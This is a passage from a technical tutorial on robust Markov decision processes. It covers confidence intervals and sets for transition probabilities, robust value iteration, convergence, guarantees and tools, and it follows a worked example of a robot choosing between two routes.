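Hoeffding's interval is as wide for a frequency of 4% as for one of 50%, but frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate much less. The Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this by using the binomial distribution directly. Suppose an outcome occurred $k$ times in $n$ trials. The upper end of the interval is the probability $p$ at which $k$ or fewer occurrences have a chance of $\alpha/2$, and the lower end is the $p$ at which $k$ or more have that chance. For the short route's crash probability, the upper end falls from 0.280 with Hoeffding's interval to 0.182 with Clopper–Pearson.

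For an outcome that never occurred in $n$ trials, the upper end is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or roughly $\ln(2/\alpha)/n$. It shrinks roughly as $1/n$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate of Hoeffding's inequality. With no crashes in 50 trips, the upper bound would be 10.9%, compared with 24.0% from Hoeffding's inequality. With none in 200 trips, the two bounds would be 2.8% and 12.0%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true probability with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the true probability and the number of trials. The Wilson score interval, a popular alternative based on the normal distribution, reaches that level only on average over the possible probabilities. A version with a continuity correction can also fall short, although Meggendorfer and colleagues state that it reaches the level for every probability. For example, with 50 trials and $\alpha = 0.00625$, the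 corrected interval starts at about 0.00059 if one crash occurs. If the true crash rate is just below that, the interval misses it whenever there is at least one crash, which happens with probability 2.9%, nearly five times the permitted error. Meggendorfer and colleagues found Wilson tighter for frequencies near one half and Clopper–Pearson tighter near 0 and 1, so for rare failures Clopper–Pearson gives a narrower interval as well as the guarantee.

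Instead of bounding each probability separately, one can bound the error of the whole distribution. Weissman and colleagues did this in 2003 for the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute errors. That sum is twice the largest amount by which the estimate understates the probability of any group of outcomes. An action with $N$ outcomes has $2^N-2$ groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full one. Applying a one-sided Hoeffding bound to each group and adding up gives

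$$
\Pr\big(\lVert p-q\rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (2^N-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^N-2}{\alpha}}.
$$

The robot's model has three distributions, so each ball gets $\alpha = 0.05/3$. For the short route, $\varepsilon$ is 0.485. At most half of that can be added to the crash probability, so the crash rate can reach 28.3%. This bound is no tighter than the Hoeffding interval's, because with two outcomes the two methods differ only in how they divide the error.

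Meggendorfer and colleagues set the $L_1$ ball aside because it scales poorly with the number of outcomes, and they cite earlier work that rewrites the model so that every action has only two outcomes. Without this rewriting, Hoeffding intervals can scale even worse. Suppose an action has 20 equally frequent outcomes, half of them bad, and 500 trials, with the same $\alpha$ of 0.05/3 for the action as a whole. The intervals allow the probability of a bad outcome to be as high as 100%, while the $L_1$ ball limits it to 63%.

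The likelihood region from the last section gets its size from a classical approximation. If $p$ is the true distribution and the counts are large, the quantity $2n\sum_j q_j\log(q_j/p_j)$ follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. The region therefore has confidence level $1-\alpha$ when

$$
\gamma = \frac{\chi^2_{N-1,\,1-\alpha}}{2n},
$$

where the numerator is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability $1-\alpha$. For three outcomes this simplifies to $\gamma = \ln(1/\alpha)/n$. The size of 0.06 in the last section was thus a 95% region for the short route taken alone. For 95% over all three of the robot's distributions, $\gamma$ rises to 0.082 and the allowed crash rates run from 0.2% to 17.0%, slightly tighter than Clopper–Pearson.

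The region's confidence level is only approximate. Suppose the true chance of not going straight to the goal is a little above 5.8%. Then just under 5% of operators will see 50 arrivals in 50 trips, and a region with $\gamma = 0.06$ built from those counts excludes the true probability. Others will see so many failures that their region excludes it too. The total error is above the nominal 5%, so a proof that needs the stated confidence level can't rely on this region when some counts are as small as 2 or 3.

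### Checking the data more than once

So far the operator has looked at the logs once, but statistical model checking usually works in rounds. It samples the system, builds an interval MDP from the counts, computes bounds on the value and takes more samples if the bounds are too far apart. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) result, which lies within a chosen distance of the true value with a chosen confidence. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) presented what they call the first practical algorithm of this kind for MDPs with no time limit on reaching the goal. It often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods with the same guarantee would have taken longer than the age of the universe even for a handful of states.

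Rebuilding the intervals after every round with the same $\alpha$ breaks the guarantee, because each new check is another chance to be wrong. If each interval is right 95% of the time, ten equally spaced checks give about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong. With no limit on the number of checks, an error becomes certain for some true probabilities. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and any other interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate. They find the mistake in most published work on the subject and say it invalidates the correctness proofs. The reported values may still be right, but their confidence levels are unsupported.

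Ashok and colleagues avoided the mistake by also dividing the error over the rounds, with shares that shrink exponentially. This is sound, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary. If the operator checks after every 50 trips and assigns half of the remaining error to each check, the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula grows linearly with the number of trips, and the half-width never falls below 0.083. Shares that shrink more slowly, for instance in proportion to $1/i^2$ at the $i$-th check, let the intervals converge.

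Kueffner and colleagues do better with confidence sequences, which are sets that contain the true distribution at all times simultaneously with probability $1-\alpha$. One of their constructions is a likelihood region with an exact guarantee. It uses any rule that predicts each trip from the trips before it. Each candidate distribution gets a ratio, which is the probability the rule assigned to the whole series of outcomes divided by the probability of the same series under the candidate. The set contains the candidates whose ratio is at most $1/\alpha$. For the true distribution, the ratio starts at 1 and has expected value 1 at every later time, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

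For the short route, with $\alpha = 0.05/3$ and a prediction rule that starts from a uniform prior over the three probabilities, the region has $\gamma = 0.171$ and allows crash rates up to 25.6%. The chi-squared region stopped at 17.0%, but it was approximate and valid for only one look at the data. Even with its stronger guarantee, the new region is tighter than the one-look Hoeffding interval, which went up to 28.0%. Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. They attribute this to both the confidence sequences and a new algorithm that refines the value bounds during sampling, so the factor of 50 doesn't measure the effect of the sets alone.

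### Intervals that can change their mind

A robot that keeps learning in operation may meet conditions that change, and then old data mislead. Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give up the confidence level in exchange for intervals that adapt quickly. Each probability starts with a prior interval $[\underline{P}, \overline{P}]$ and a pair of strengths $\underline{n} \le \overline{n}$, which indicate how many trials the prior is worth. After $N$ new trials with $k$ occurrences of the outcome, the new bounds are weighted averages of the old bounds and the new frequency:

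$$
\underline{P}' = \frac{\overline{n}\,\underline{P}+k}{\overline{n}+N}, \qquad \overline{P}' = \frac{\overline{n}\,\overline{P}+k}{\overline{n}+N}.
$$

Both strengths then grow by $N$. These formulas apply when the new frequencies lie inside the current intervals. A frequency outside them is a prior-data conflict, and the update for the bound it violates uses the smaller strength $\underline{n}$, which gives the new data more weight. For example, suppose an interval of 0.40 to 0.50 has strengths 5 and 10, and ten new trials all succeed. The upper bound becomes $(5 \times 0.50 + 10)/15 = 0.83$, the lower bound becomes $(10 \times 0.40 + 10)/20 = 0.70$, and the interval's width grows from 0.10 to 0.13.

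This reading applies the rule to each outcome separately. The printed definition switches strengths for all of an action's outcomes as soon as one of them conflicts. Under that definition, a conflict in an action with two outcomes affects both bounds, and the interval in the example would shrink to 0.80–0.83. But the paper describes intervals that widen after surprising data, so the separate reading is probably intended.

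With the settings from the experiments (a prior of 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10), the robot's 50 short trips give intervals of 0.750 to 0.917 for reaching the goal and 0.033 to 0.200 for a crash. These look like reasonable alternatives to the intervals in the table. But the 2,000 trips on the long route, processed in one batch, give an interval of 0.8955 to 0.9005 for reaching the goal, which is too narrow. The width shrinks in proportion to the number of trials while the sampling error shrinks only with its square root, so the intervals eventually become narrower than the error they should cover. If the true probability were exactly 0.90, an interval built this way from 2,000 trips would contain it only about one time in four. The intervals converge to the true probability in the long run, but they have no confidence level for any finite number of trials, so Meggendorfer and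 colleagues rule them out for PAC results.

Suilen and colleagues tested the method in six environments:

- a chain of 30 states in which every step either advances or resets to the beginning
- a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance problem
- a slippery 10 × 10 grid with traps
- a bandit problem, a single choice among 99 actions with different chances of success
- two versions of a betting game, with a win probability of 0.8 or 0.2 per bet

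They compared it with Hoeffding intervals, plain point estimates and sets from UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. Each run covered up to a million trajectories, and every experiment was repeated 100 times. Their intervals led to an optimal policy soonest in every environment, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, bad early estimates led all three interval methods to choose wrong actions. Their intervals and the Hoeffding intervals recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 took more than 100,000. Point estimates went wrong in the unfavourable betting game and took almost 10,000 trajectories to recover.

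The comparison with UCRL2 is lopsided. UCRL2 surrounds each estimated distribution with an $L_1$ ball of radius

$$
\sqrt{\frac{14\,|S|\,\ln(2|A|\,t/\alpha)}{n}},
$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $t$ is the number of steps so far. Suilen and colleagues used this radius as the half-width of every single interval. On the chain, with their error rate of 1%, it stays above 1 until the robot has tried an action about 6,400 times in the same state. By then a Hoeffding half-width would be about 0.03. They attribute UCRL2's slowness to its broader exploration, but a radius this large is probably enough to explain most of it.

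The experiments also measured whether the learned model overestimated each policy's performance. They subtracted the policy's true performance from its worst-case performance in the learned model, so a positive result is an overestimate. Point estimates were particularly prone to overestimation, while the interval methods usually avoided it. This is decent evidence that the adaptive intervals work as a heuristic, since planning against the worst case in every state leaves some margin even when individual intervals miss the true value. But six small environments can't show how often the method fails elsewhere, so these results don't replace a guarantee.

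The published formula for the Hoeffding intervals in these experiments divided the half-width by the number of transitions instead of dividing the permitted error. For the robot, that would give a half-width of 0.024 after 50 trips, a tenth of the correct one. A later version of the paper corrects the formula but still centres the intervals on an estimate that includes a prior, which in the experiments was equivalent to nine extra occurrences of every outcome. Hoeffding's inequality requires centring on the observed frequency, so it doesn't justify these intervals. The method also recomputes the intervals after every round with the same error rate, the mistake Kueffner and colleagues describe.

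The adaptive intervals' one clear advantage is that they can adjust when the transition probabilities change. In a further test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the chain's transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 trajectories, so that the opposite action became the best one. They capped the strengths (at 20 and 30, or at 200 and 300) to stop old data from outweighing new data, and made exploration partly random. Only the adaptive intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and lower caps made them adapt faster. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because those have no meaning when the distribution changes.

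### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for promising

While the robot is still learning, the operator has to decide which route it should try next. A common principle, used by UCRL2, is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The robot assumes the best distribution in each set and follows the policy that would then be best. With the Hoeffding intervals from the table, the short route could reach the goal with probability 1, while the long route reaches it with probability at most 0.984, counting recoveries. An optimistic robot therefore takes the short route. It either benefits from a route that is as good as assumed or makes extra trips that narrow the interval and show that the route is worse.

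For a guarantee, the operator has to assume the worst distribution in the same sets. The chance of going straight to the goal might then be as low as 0.660 on the short route but no lower than 0.862 on the long one. The short route has less data, which attracts an optimistic planner but deters a pessimistic one. Suilen and colleagues' method collects data with the optimistic policy and, whenever the user stops it, outputs the robust policy and its worst-case performance. For comparison, they changed UCRL2, which normally outputs optimistic policies, to do the same. An operator who has only a fixed set of logs and can't order more trips has no use for the optimistic policy.

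Optimistic exploration sends the robot into places where the data do least to rule out a crash, which is fine in a simulator or a test hall but not on a public road. Kueffner and colleagues, whose method also explores unsafe states, point to separate research on systems that have to stay safe while they learn. Optimistic exploration also makes the number of trials of each action depend on earlier outcomes, since a route with poor early results gets fewer later trips. Fixed-sample intervals assume that the number of trials was set in advance, but confidence sequences don't, because they hold at every number of trials at once.

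### Uncertainty that more trips can't remove

All the sets so far shrink as data accumulate, but some questions about an MDP have a range of possible answers even when every transition probability is known. Suppose the robot took the short route and crashed, and the operator wants to know whether it would have reached the goal on the long one. If a failing battery caused the crash, the long route would have ended badly too. If an obstacle on the short route caused it, the long route might have been fine. Both explanations fit the same transition probabilities. Given only those probabilities, the chance that the long route would have led straight to the goal could be anything from 0 to 1. More trips can't narrow this range, because no trip takes both routes.

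Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, handle this causal ambiguity together with sampling error. They start from an interval MDP estimated from data and derive formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all the MDPs in the intervals and all the causal models that fit them. These bounds define a new interval MDP, and pessimistic planning in it finds the fewest action changes that would have secured a better outcome. The bounds are exact except for the lower bound in one case, which is valid but may be loose. To keep the bounds from being as wide as 0 to 1, Lally and colleagues restrict the causal models with two assumptions. The first is, roughly, that an outcome that did occur can't become less likely in the counterfactual. The second is that the outcome changes only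 if some alternative becomes more likely relative to the one that occurred. Both are plausible for many systems, but the trip logs can't confirm them, so a 95% confidence level for the intervals carries over to the counterfactual bounds only if the assumptions are true.

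## Carrying the sets through planning

Planning with uncertainty sets works like ordinary planning with one more step inside it. If the sets are rectangular by state and action, the best robust values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{F}_s^a} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

The minimum inside the brackets is the inner problem. Rectangularity is what allows a separate minimum for each action. Robust value iteration solves the equation by repeated updates. To update one state:

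1. Fix the values of the next states at their current estimates.
2. For each action, find the distribution in its set that gives the lowest expected next value.
3. Add the immediate reward and keep the action with the highest total.

Each pass does this for every state, and the passes continue until the values settle. Maximising in the second step instead gives the optimistic values, the best that any model in the sets allows. Robust planning adds only the second step, so the extra computing time depends on how long the inner problem takes to solve.

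### Filling up the worst outcomes first

For intervals, sorting is enough. Suilen and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each one its lower bound, and compute how much probability is left over.
3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound until the leftover runs out. The last state raised may get only part of the way.

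On the long route, with the Hoeffding intervals from the last section, the lower bounds on the probabilities are 0.862 for the goal and 0.012 each for the recovery area and a crash. They add up to 0.886, which leaves 0.114 to assign. A crash has the lowest value, so its probability goes up to its upper bound of 0.088, which uses 0.076. The remaining 0.038 raises the recovery area to 0.050, and the goal stays at 0.862.

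No permitted distribution is worse than the one this procedure produces. If a distribution has one state below its upper bound and a better state above its lower bound, moving a little probability from the better state to the worse one lowers the expected value. The procedure stops exactly when no such move is left. The inner problem is also a linear program, but sorting avoids the need for a solver. The order depends only on the values, so one sort of all the states can serve every action in a pass.

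The procedure for an $L_1$ ball is similar. It adds half the radius to the probability of the worst next state and removes the same total from the best states, starting with the very best.

### One-dimensional search for curved sets

Likelihood regions and relative-entropy balls have curved boundaries, so nature's worst-case choice cannot be found by moving each probability to a fixed bound. The inner problem has one unknown for each next state. Nilim and El Ghaoui use convex duality to reduce it to minimising a convex function of one variable, which they solve by bisection.

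The solution can also be written out directly. For a likelihood region around the estimate $q$, setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero shows that the worst distribution has the form

$$p_j = \frac{q_j/(V_j-\theta)}{\sum_k q_k/(V_k-\theta)}, \qquad \theta < \min_k V_k.$$

When $\theta$ is far below all the values, the denominators $V_j - \theta$ are nearly equal and $p$ is close to $q$. As $\theta$ rises towards the lowest value, the probability of the worst outcome grows. The distance $\sum_j q_j \log(q_j/p_j)$ increases with $\theta$, so the search only has to find the $\theta$ at which the distance equals the size $\gamma$ of the region.

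The short route has $\gamma = 0.06$ and next-state values of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the goal, the recovery area and a crash. The distance is too small at $\theta = -1$ (0.012) and too large at $\theta = -0.1$ (0.238). Repeatedly halving the range between them gives $\theta \approx -0.323$. The worst distribution is then (0.793, 0.062, 0.144), and the chance of reaching the goal is 84.3%. If the worst outcome never occurred in the logs, the formula gives it zero probability. If the distance is still below $\gamma$ when $\theta$ reaches that outcome's value, the rest of the allowance is used to give the outcome some probability.

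For a relative-entropy ball, the weights $p_j$ are proportional to $q_j e^{-V_j/\tau}$, and the search is over $\tau$. A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the probability on the worst outcomes, and a large $\tau$ leaves the estimate $q$ almost unchanged.

Each trial value of $\theta$ or $\tau$ takes one pass over the next states, and twenty halvings shrink the search range by a factor of a million. Nilim and El Ghaoui bound the computation for one inner problem by a multiple of $n \log(v_{\max}/\delta)$, where $n$ is the number of states, $v_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the values and $\delta$ is the permitted error. This multiplies the computation of ordinary value iteration by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Likelihood regions are therefore not much harder to plan with than intervals, so an operator can choose between them on statistical grounds.

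### The robot changes route

The robot's robust values take two passes, like its nominal ones. In the first pass, the recovery area gets 0.680, the lower bound on its success probability. The short route gets 0.660 and the long route 0.862. In the second pass, the sorting procedure gives:

- short route: 0.660 + 0.060 × 0.680 = 0.701
- long route: 0.862 + 0.050 × 0.680 = 0.896

The robust plan takes the long route, while the nominal plan takes the short one. Switching to the robust plan lowers the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points if the point estimates are exact, but it raises the guaranteed chance of success by 19.5 points.

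The optimistic values are 1 for the short route and 0.984 for the long one, so the short route's chance of success lies between 0.701 and 1, and the long route's between 0.896 and 0.984. Because the short route's range contains the long route's, we can't conclude from the data that the long route is better, only that the operator can guarantee a higher chance of success on it.

The intervals for the long route's first step account for 0.076 of the 0.088 total width of the route's range. The recovery area has much wider intervals but contributes only 0.012, because the robot goes there on 5% of trips in both the worst and best cases. An error in a transition probability affects the result in proportion to how often the robot reaches the state where that transition starts, so extra trips are most useful on the long route's first step. For the short route, about 1,440 trips with the same frequencies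 would be enough to raise its guarantee above 0.896.

The choice of route doesn't depend on Hoeffding's inequality. All the sets below have a 95% confidence level for the whole model, though the level is approximate for the likelihood regions.

| Sets | Short route, guaranteed | Long route, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.701 | 0.896 |
| $L_1$ balls | 0.699 | 0.896 |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 0.793 | 0.919 |
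| Likelihood regions | 0.814 | 0.921 |

Better statistical methods help most where data are scarce, raising the short route's guarantee by up to 11 points and the long route's by less than 3.

### Why the values settle

The robot's calculation ends after two passes because its model has no loops. In a model with loops, every pass can change the values again, but discounting gives a reason to expect them to converge. With a discount factor $\nu$ below 1, a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\nu^k$, and the inner minimum in the Bellman equation is multiplied by $\nu$.

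Let $V$ and $W$ be two sets of estimated values that differ by at most $D$ in any state, and let $p^*$ be the worst distribution for $W$. Under $p^*$, the expected value of $V$ exceeds that of $W$ by at most $D$, and the worst case for $V$ is no higher than its expected value under $p^*$. So the worst case for $V$ exceeds the worst case for $W$ by at most $D$, and the same argument works with $V$ and $W$ exchanged. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase the difference. After one pass, the two sets of values therefore differ by at most $\nu D$.

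The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and every pass multiplies the distance to it by at most $\nu$, whatever the starting values. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\nu = 0.95$, no value can exceed 20, so 150 passes starting from zero bring the error below 0.01.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also give a stopping rule. For a total error of at most $\eta$, they solve each inner problem to within $(1-\nu)\eta/2\nu$ and stop when two successive passes differ by less than the same amount. The two errors then contribute at most $\eta/2$ each. (Their printed algorithm ends by choosing the action with the highest cost, although the aim is to minimise cost. Their theorem correctly uses the lowest.) With a fixed number of steps $N$, the computation works backwards from the last step and ends after $N$ passes, so convergence is not an issue. An error of $\eta/N$ in each inner problem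 adds up to at most $\eta$.

Reaching a goal with no time limit involves no discounting, so the argument above no longer holds. In an example from the PRISM slides, a robot in its starting state can go east, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is, or south, where the probabilities are intervals. In the state to the east, the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal reaches its final value of 0.46 in the first pass. In the starting state, the limit is also 0.46, but the value is 0.39 after one pass, 0.436 after two and 0.4504 after three, and it is within 0.00002 of the limit after ten.

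South is the better action in the first two passes and east from the third onwards. After that, each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.4, the chance of staying put. The update here is a contraction, as the slides say, meaning that it always brings two sets of values closer together, but this is not true in general. For example, if an action left the robot in place with certainty, its update would return the current value unchanged, and any sufficiently high value would satisfy the equation.

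Starting from zero avoids this problem. After $k$ passes, each value is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps, so the values rise towards the right answer and never overshoot it. Stopping early is therefore safe when computing a guaranteed probability of success, but not when computing the highest possible probability of a crash, which an unfinished calculation underestimates. For ordinary MDPs, Suilen and colleagues list several variants of value iteration that address such accuracy and convergence problems, including interval iteration and sound value iteration.

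### When a fixed rule is enough

With discounted rewards and sets that are rectangular by state and action, at least one optimal robust policy assigns a fixed action to each state. In the equation, each action has a single worst-case total, and choosing randomly between two actions gives an average of their totals, which can't exceed the higher one. The solution doesn't depend on time, so neither does the best action. The same kind of policy suffices for maximising the probability of eventually reaching a goal. With a deadline, the best action can depend on how many steps are left.

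Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that, under these conditions, the guaranteed result is the same whether nature chooses its distributions before seeing the policy, after seeing it, or step by step as the process unfolds. Nature can achieve the worst case with one fixed distribution for each state and action, even if the planner knows them all in advance.

Sets that are rectangular only by state need more work, because nature has to spread its choices over several actions at once. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, treat the case where all the actions in a state share one budget for deviations from the estimates. To solve the inner problem of how low nature can push the value within this budget, they pick a target value and compute, for each action separately, the smallest deviation that lowers that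 action's value to the target. If these deviations add up to no more than the budget, nature can reach the target. Bisection then finds the lowest reachable target.

Suppose the robot's two routes share an $L_1$ budget of 0.2, with the recovery area at 0.80. Moving probability from the goal to a crash lowers a route's value by half the $L_1$ distance used. Nature can therefore lower both routes to a common value $v$ satisfying $2(0.948 - v) + 2(0.940 - v) = 0.2$, which gives $v = 0.894$. The robot can guarantee that value by choosing between the routes with a fair coin. If nature had a separate budget of 0.2 for each route, the guarantee would be only 0.848. A shared budget assumes a weaker nature, which is justified only if there is reason to believe that the estimates for both routes can't be badly wrong together.

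This approach soon fails as the links between the sets become more general. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and others that, without further restrictions on the rewards, planning splits into one problem per state essentially only when the sets are rectangular by state and action or by state.

### Why the guarantee applies to the real robot

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all models that the uncertainty sets allow and $P^*$ the true model. Write $V_\pi^P$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in model $P$, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the planner computes from the logs. If the sets have confidence level $1-\alpha$, the proof takes three steps:

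1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the drawing of the data, $P^*$ is in $\mathcal{P}$.
2. Whenever it is, $\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_\pi^P \le V_\pi^{P^*}$ for every policy $\pi$, because $P^*$ is one of the models over which the minimum runs.
3. In particular, this holds for $\hat\pi$. Its robust value is therefore a valid lower bound on its true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

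A dynamic nature can only lower the robust value, so the bound still holds. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use the same reasoning in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They derive a confidence region from an observed history of the process, then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

The second step applies to all policies at once, so the planner can use the same logs to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Doing this with point estimates makes the predicted value too high on average. But if the true model is in $\mathcal{P}$, every policy's lower bound is correct, including that of the policy chosen for having the highest one. The probability of error therefore stays within the permitted 5%, however many policies the operator compares.

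The same argument with a maximum in place of the minimum proves that the optimistic value is an upper bound. Both bounds depend on the same event, so with 95% confidence the long route's true chance of success is between 0.896 and 0.984 and, simultaneously, the short route's is above 0.701.

In practice a computer finds the minimum only approximately, and an error in the wrong direction would invalidate the bound. Nilim and El Ghaoui's bisection errs on the safe side, because the worst-case cost it returns is never below the true one. Stopping the passes early adds another error, which the operator has to subtract from the guarantee unless the passes approach the answer from the safe side.

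### More steps, more doubt

Suilen and colleagues note that estimation errors can accumulate along a path through a learned model. Suppose a robot has to complete 50 steps in a row, and the chance of getting through each step is known to lie between 0.98 and 0.995. The chance of completing all 50 lies between

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.995^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

An interval only 0.015 wide has become one more than 0.41 wide. The data need not be poor for this to happen. At a 95% level, an interval 0.015 wide takes roughly 1,000 trials with the Clopper–Pearson method and about 33,000 with Hoeffding's inequality. The ratio between the interval's upper and lower ends grows exponentially with the number of steps. It is about 2 after 50 steps and nearly 2,000 after 500, when the chance of success lies somewhere between 0.004% and 8%.

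If all 50 steps have the same unknown success rate, this range is exactly what the interval implies, since a rate of 0.98 would apply to every step. If they are 50 different steps with separate data, the range is much too cautious, because the errors in the estimates are independent and very unlikely to all be near the bad end. If each estimate is 0.9875 and each interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, the overall chance of success would typically lie between about 0.51 and 0.56. The combined effect of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of steps, but nature can pick the worst end of every interval, which makes the effect grow in proportion to the number of steps. A rectangular model gives the same range in both situations.

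With discounting, steps in the distant future count for little, so the effect of the errors is bounded. Compare two models, $p$ and $q$, whose distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $L_1$ distance at every state and action. Let the rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, fix a policy, and let $D$ be the largest difference between its values $V_p$ and $V_q$ in any state. In each state, the rewards cancel and the difference is

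$$V_p - V_q = \nu \sum_{s'} \big(p(s')-q(s')\big) V_p(s') + \nu \sum_{s'} q(s') \big(V_p(s')-V_q(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of one step under the wrong distribution. Since $p$ and $q$ both add up to 1, at most $\varepsilon/2$ of probability moves, between states whose values differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\nu)$. The second sum is the error carried over from later steps and is at most $D$. Therefore

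$$D \le \nu\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\nu} + \nu D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\nu\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\nu)^2}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\nu)$, which is roughly the number of steps that still matter. One factor of the horizon comes from the size of the values, and the other from the number of steps at which model error can enter. Doubling the effective horizon quadruples the bound, so $\varepsilon$ must shrink to a quarter to keep the bound the same. This takes sixteen times the data, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. If the sets are balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the estimates, two models in them can differ by $2\varepsilon$, which doubles the bound on how far the guarantee can fall below the true value.

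The bound is usually loose. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step until it fails, with $\nu = 0.98$ and a success rate of either 0.98 or 0.995 per step. Its value is 25.3 in the first case and 40.2 in the second, a difference of 14.9. The two distributions are 0.03 apart, and the formula allows a difference of about 37. The formula assumes that, at every step, all the probability that differs between the distributions shifts between the best and worst conceivable states, which happens in few systems.

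### Software and model sizes

The established verification tools PRISM and Storm can plan with interval MDPs. In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues say that support for other kinds of robust MDP is limited. They describe PRISM as slightly ahead for interval models, for instance in its support for building them, and Storm as stronger on parametric MDPs. They also say the tools should add support for $L_1$ balls and for sets that are rectangular only by state.

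Robust value iteration suits graphics processors because each state's update doesn't depend on the others within a pass. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a Julia package that exploits this. It compares the package with PRISM and bmdp-tool on 35 interval MDPs and reports speed-ups of 50 to 200 times over the state of the art, which come partly from the hardware and partly from the code. The largest model took 4.88 GB of memory in the package, compared with 6.32 GB in PRISM and 5.38 GB in bmdp-tool. If each transition needs two eight-byte bounds, each with a four-byte index, 4.88 GB can hold about 200 million transitions. At the time, the package could only handle reaching a goal and optimising rewards, with temporal logic planned for later.

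For sets with a shared budget per state, the choice of algorithm matters more than the hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that one pass over an ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes on the order of $AS^2$ operations, while a general-purpose interior-point solver takes about $A^3S^3$ for the robust version. Their methods add only a logarithmic factor to $AS^2$ for weighted $L_1$ balls and for sets based on relative entropy in either direction. Weighted ellipsoids take an extra factor of $S$. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast methods take 10 million operations, ellipsoids 10 billion and the general solver a trillion. In their experiments, the methods ran several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers.

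Computation times also depend on how the uncertainty enters the model. In a factored MDP, several variables describe the state and each has its own transition distribution, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the variables' individual probabilities. If each distribution is known only to lie in a set, the inner problem contains products of unknowns and is no longer convex. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) compares three ways to handle this. Vertex enumeration checks every combination of corners of the sets and gives the exact answer. Interval arithmetic multiplies the bounds to get one interval for each joint outcome. A McCormick relaxation bounds each product with linear inequalities.

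The aircraft model in these tests has 11,153 states and 1,262,099 transitions, and higher robust values are better. The chain model has 100 states and 3,136 transitions, and lower values are better.

| Model and size of the sets | Vertex enumeration | Interval arithmetic | McCormick relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 0.01 | 0.85 in 2,674 s | 0.83 in 5 s | 0.85 in 45 s |
| Aircraft, 0.04 | 0.56 in 1,642 s | 0.42 in 5 s | 0.56 in 42 s |
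| Aircraft, 0.1 | 0.04 in 1,011 s | 0.004 in 4 s | 0.04 in 46 s |
| Chain, 0.01 | 266 in 106 s | 299 in 0.5 s | 266 in 5 s |
| Chain, 0.1 | 1,020 in 5,173 s | 6,356 in 5 s | 1,020 in 26 s |

Interval arithmetic is by far the fastest method and remains valid, but it does not account for the factors that joint outcomes share. This loosens the results only slightly when the sets are small. With the largest sets, its guarantee for the aircraft is a tenth of the exact value, and the cost it computes for the chain is six times too high. The McCormick relaxation matches the exact value to the printed precision in every row and takes less than a minute. A model with over a million transitions is therefore practical to solve, provided the relaxation stays as tight on other models as it did on these.

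Another way to save time is to solve fewer inner problems. Robust policy iteration fixes a policy, computes its worst-case values, switches to actions that do better against those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. While evaluating a policy, it solves the inner problem for only one action per state. Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs, in contrast to what experiments found for ordinary MDPs, but they know of no extensive experiment that confirms the advantage. Puggelli and colleagues avoid repeated passes by using duality to combine the inner problems of all the states into a single convex program.

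## Checking safety requirements over every model in the set

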